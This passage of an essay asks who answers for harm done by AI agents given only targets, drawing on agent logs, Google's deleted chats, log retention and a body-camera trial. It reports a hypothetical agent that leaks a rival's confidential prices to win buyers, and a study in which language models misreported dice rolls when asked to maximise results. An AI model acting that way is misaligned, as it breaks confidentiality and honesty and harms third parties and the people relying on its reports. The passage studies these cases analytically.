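Suppose the sales executive types the instruction herself this time: "Win back as many lost buyers as you can by Friday." The agent tells one buyer what a rival pays, and the buyer returns. The log contains her exact words, but it doesn't show whether her intention was innocent, because an honest manager could have typed the same thing. The euphemisms of the Cold War were ambiguous in the same way.

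Businesses already give software goals like this. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm that prompted drivers to move in order to create a shortage and raise fares. They also mention rental software that was advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that fixed prices unlawfully. Probably nobody had to type an order to break the law.

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that people authorise a task in general terms and then approve single steps, while the harm comes from all the steps together. An approval record could show 47 approved steps without showing what they led to. In Huang's view, someone who gives an instruction without defining the outcome has "granted a license" rather than set a task. He leaves open who should answer for what happens under such a licence.

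One reply is that the person who gave the agent discretion should answer for what it does, and that the log helps to prove her responsibility. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. An executive who knows that agents cut corners when given only a target, and still gives them only a target, has taken such a risk, and the log records her instruction. When instructions were oral hints, investigators had to argue about what was said. With a log, they can establish that she asked for the work by Friday and did not mention confidentiality.

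Investigators can also check whether a limit would have helped. In the dice game, the most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the instruction forbidding the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. Investigators could rerun the executive's instruction with and without a similar sentence about confidential prices. If the extra sentence nearly always prevented the leak, she passed up a precaution that would have taken ten seconds.

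What a leader does after reading an agent's report may be better evidence of what she meant than her original instruction. If the agent's first report presented quoting a rival's prices as a success, and she read it and gave the same instruction the following week, she can hardly say that she meant something else.

This reply works well against a leader who had been warned, but less well otherwise. Most ordinary business instructions state a goal and leave out the limits because the speaker assumes everyone knows them. It isn't reckless to tell an experienced employee to "increase sales", and a manager new to agents may sincerely expect the same common sense from a machine. Investigators still have to prove what the leader knew, and any warning may have come in a conversation that no harness records.

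If courts treated it as reckless to give an agent only a target, lawyers would also adapt, and firms could automatically add "act lawfully and ethically" to every instruction. Köbis and colleagues tested a similar reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after it, but the other three models mostly did not. Investigators should therefore give a firm little credit for a standard sentence that nobody chose for the task.

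### Google's chats

A leader who has already written something damaging can still hope that the message won't be kept. In the best-documented example, Google, facing antitrust scrutiny in 2008, told employees to be careful what they wrote and made internal chats off the record by default. Employees who wanted to keep a chat usually had to turn its history on.

Three federal judges have criticised Google for failing to preserve employees' chats. One of them, James Donato in San Francisco, let jurors assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case against the games company Epic. His findings describe an employee who mentioned a legal duty to preserve evidence but still preferred to keep the chat history off. In a 2021 chat that was also in evidence in the litigation, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked whether the group could turn its history off. According to the plaintiffs,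 he tried to delete that request seconds later.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He didn't sanction Google for this, since he had found against it anyway, but warned that it might be sanctioned next time. Judge Leonie Brinkema criticised the same practices in April 2025, when she ruled against Google over advertising technology, and also saw no need for a sanction.

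Google said it had handed over millions of documents and had told employees to save relevant chats. In 2023 it began automatically saving the chats of employees who had a duty to preserve them. Google lost all three cases, so the deletions did not protect the company from liability. They may well have protected individuals, since the judgments fell on the firm and nobody can now say which executives knew what.

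### How long do companies keep agents' logs?

There is much less evidence about agents. Companies rarely publish their retention settings and often accept the vendor's. In 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the session records on a user's computer after 30 days unless the user changed the setting. Huang reports that only 28 percent of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Such figures usually rely on companies' own reports, but they suggest that carelessness is a bigger problem than concealment, at least for now.

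AI meeting assistants can turn an oral order back into text. If one had been running when the sales executive told her team to clear the backlog, it would have recorded her words. Companies can avoid this without giving up the assistant. Microsoft, for example, has given administrators a setting that lets Copilot answer questions during a Teams meeting without saving a transcript afterwards. Many corporate lawyers advise boards to keep AI note-takers out of meetings, or to delete the transcript once the directors have approved the minutes.

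The Fed's staff did much the same with their tapes. There are good reasons for this. A transcript preserves every clumsy joke and half-formed idea, and directors who expect a hostile lawyer to read it may stop asking awkward questions, as the Fed's newer members did. But the people who write the minutes know what the board would like to have said, and that can influence what they record.

An investigator can't infer a motive from a short retention period alone, but the history of the setting may help. A 30-day period means very little if it was the vendor's default. A cut from a year to 30 days, made a week after an agent's first serious mistake, would need explaining. Firms should therefore record who changes these settings and why, since such a record takes almost no space and contains hardly any personal data.

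### Does recording change conduct by itself?

All these manoeuvres assume that leaders mind being recorded. Many people hoped that police officers would mind too, and would use less force if they wore body cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers, gave none to the other 1,035, and followed both groups for at least seven months.

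The cameras had no statistically significant effect on use of force or complaints from the public. Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than the other group, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The officers did use the cameras, uploading an average of about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 in the other group.

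Yokum and colleagues considered several ways the trial could have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have changed their behavior too, but force and complaints did not shift across the department when the cameras arrived. Officers might already have been restrained by the chance of bystanders filming them, but the police cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are filming. Officers also reported their own use of force, so the data would not have shown a fall in unreported violence, though the researchers think a large hidden effect is unlikely. Trials elsewhere have found more force at some sites and less at others.

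The comparison with agent logs holds in part. The police department kept the footage, as a firm keeps its log, and officers could expect that nobody would watch most of it. A camera also points at the person on the street and not at the police chief who set the policy, much as a log records the employee who types and not the executive who sets the deadline. The comparison is weaker in other ways. An officer may decide to use force in a second or two, while an executive can reread an instruction before she sends it. Officers had to switch their cameras on for every call, but an executive can avoid the log by phoning someone. The trial also measured how officers behaved, not whether footage helped anyone decide who was to blame afterwards.

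The Fed's members, by contrast, changed how they spoke almost as soon as they knew about the transcripts. They had time to prepare and could be sure that journalists, economists and future employers would read them. Expecting a reader probably changes people's behavior more than being recorded does, although two such different settings can't prove it. If people read the engineering firm's log only after a leak, the sales executive is like the officer with a camera. She is more like the Fed governor if an auditor reads ten of her instructions every month and asks her about one. In that case, the auditor should also ask what she discussed with her team on Monday.
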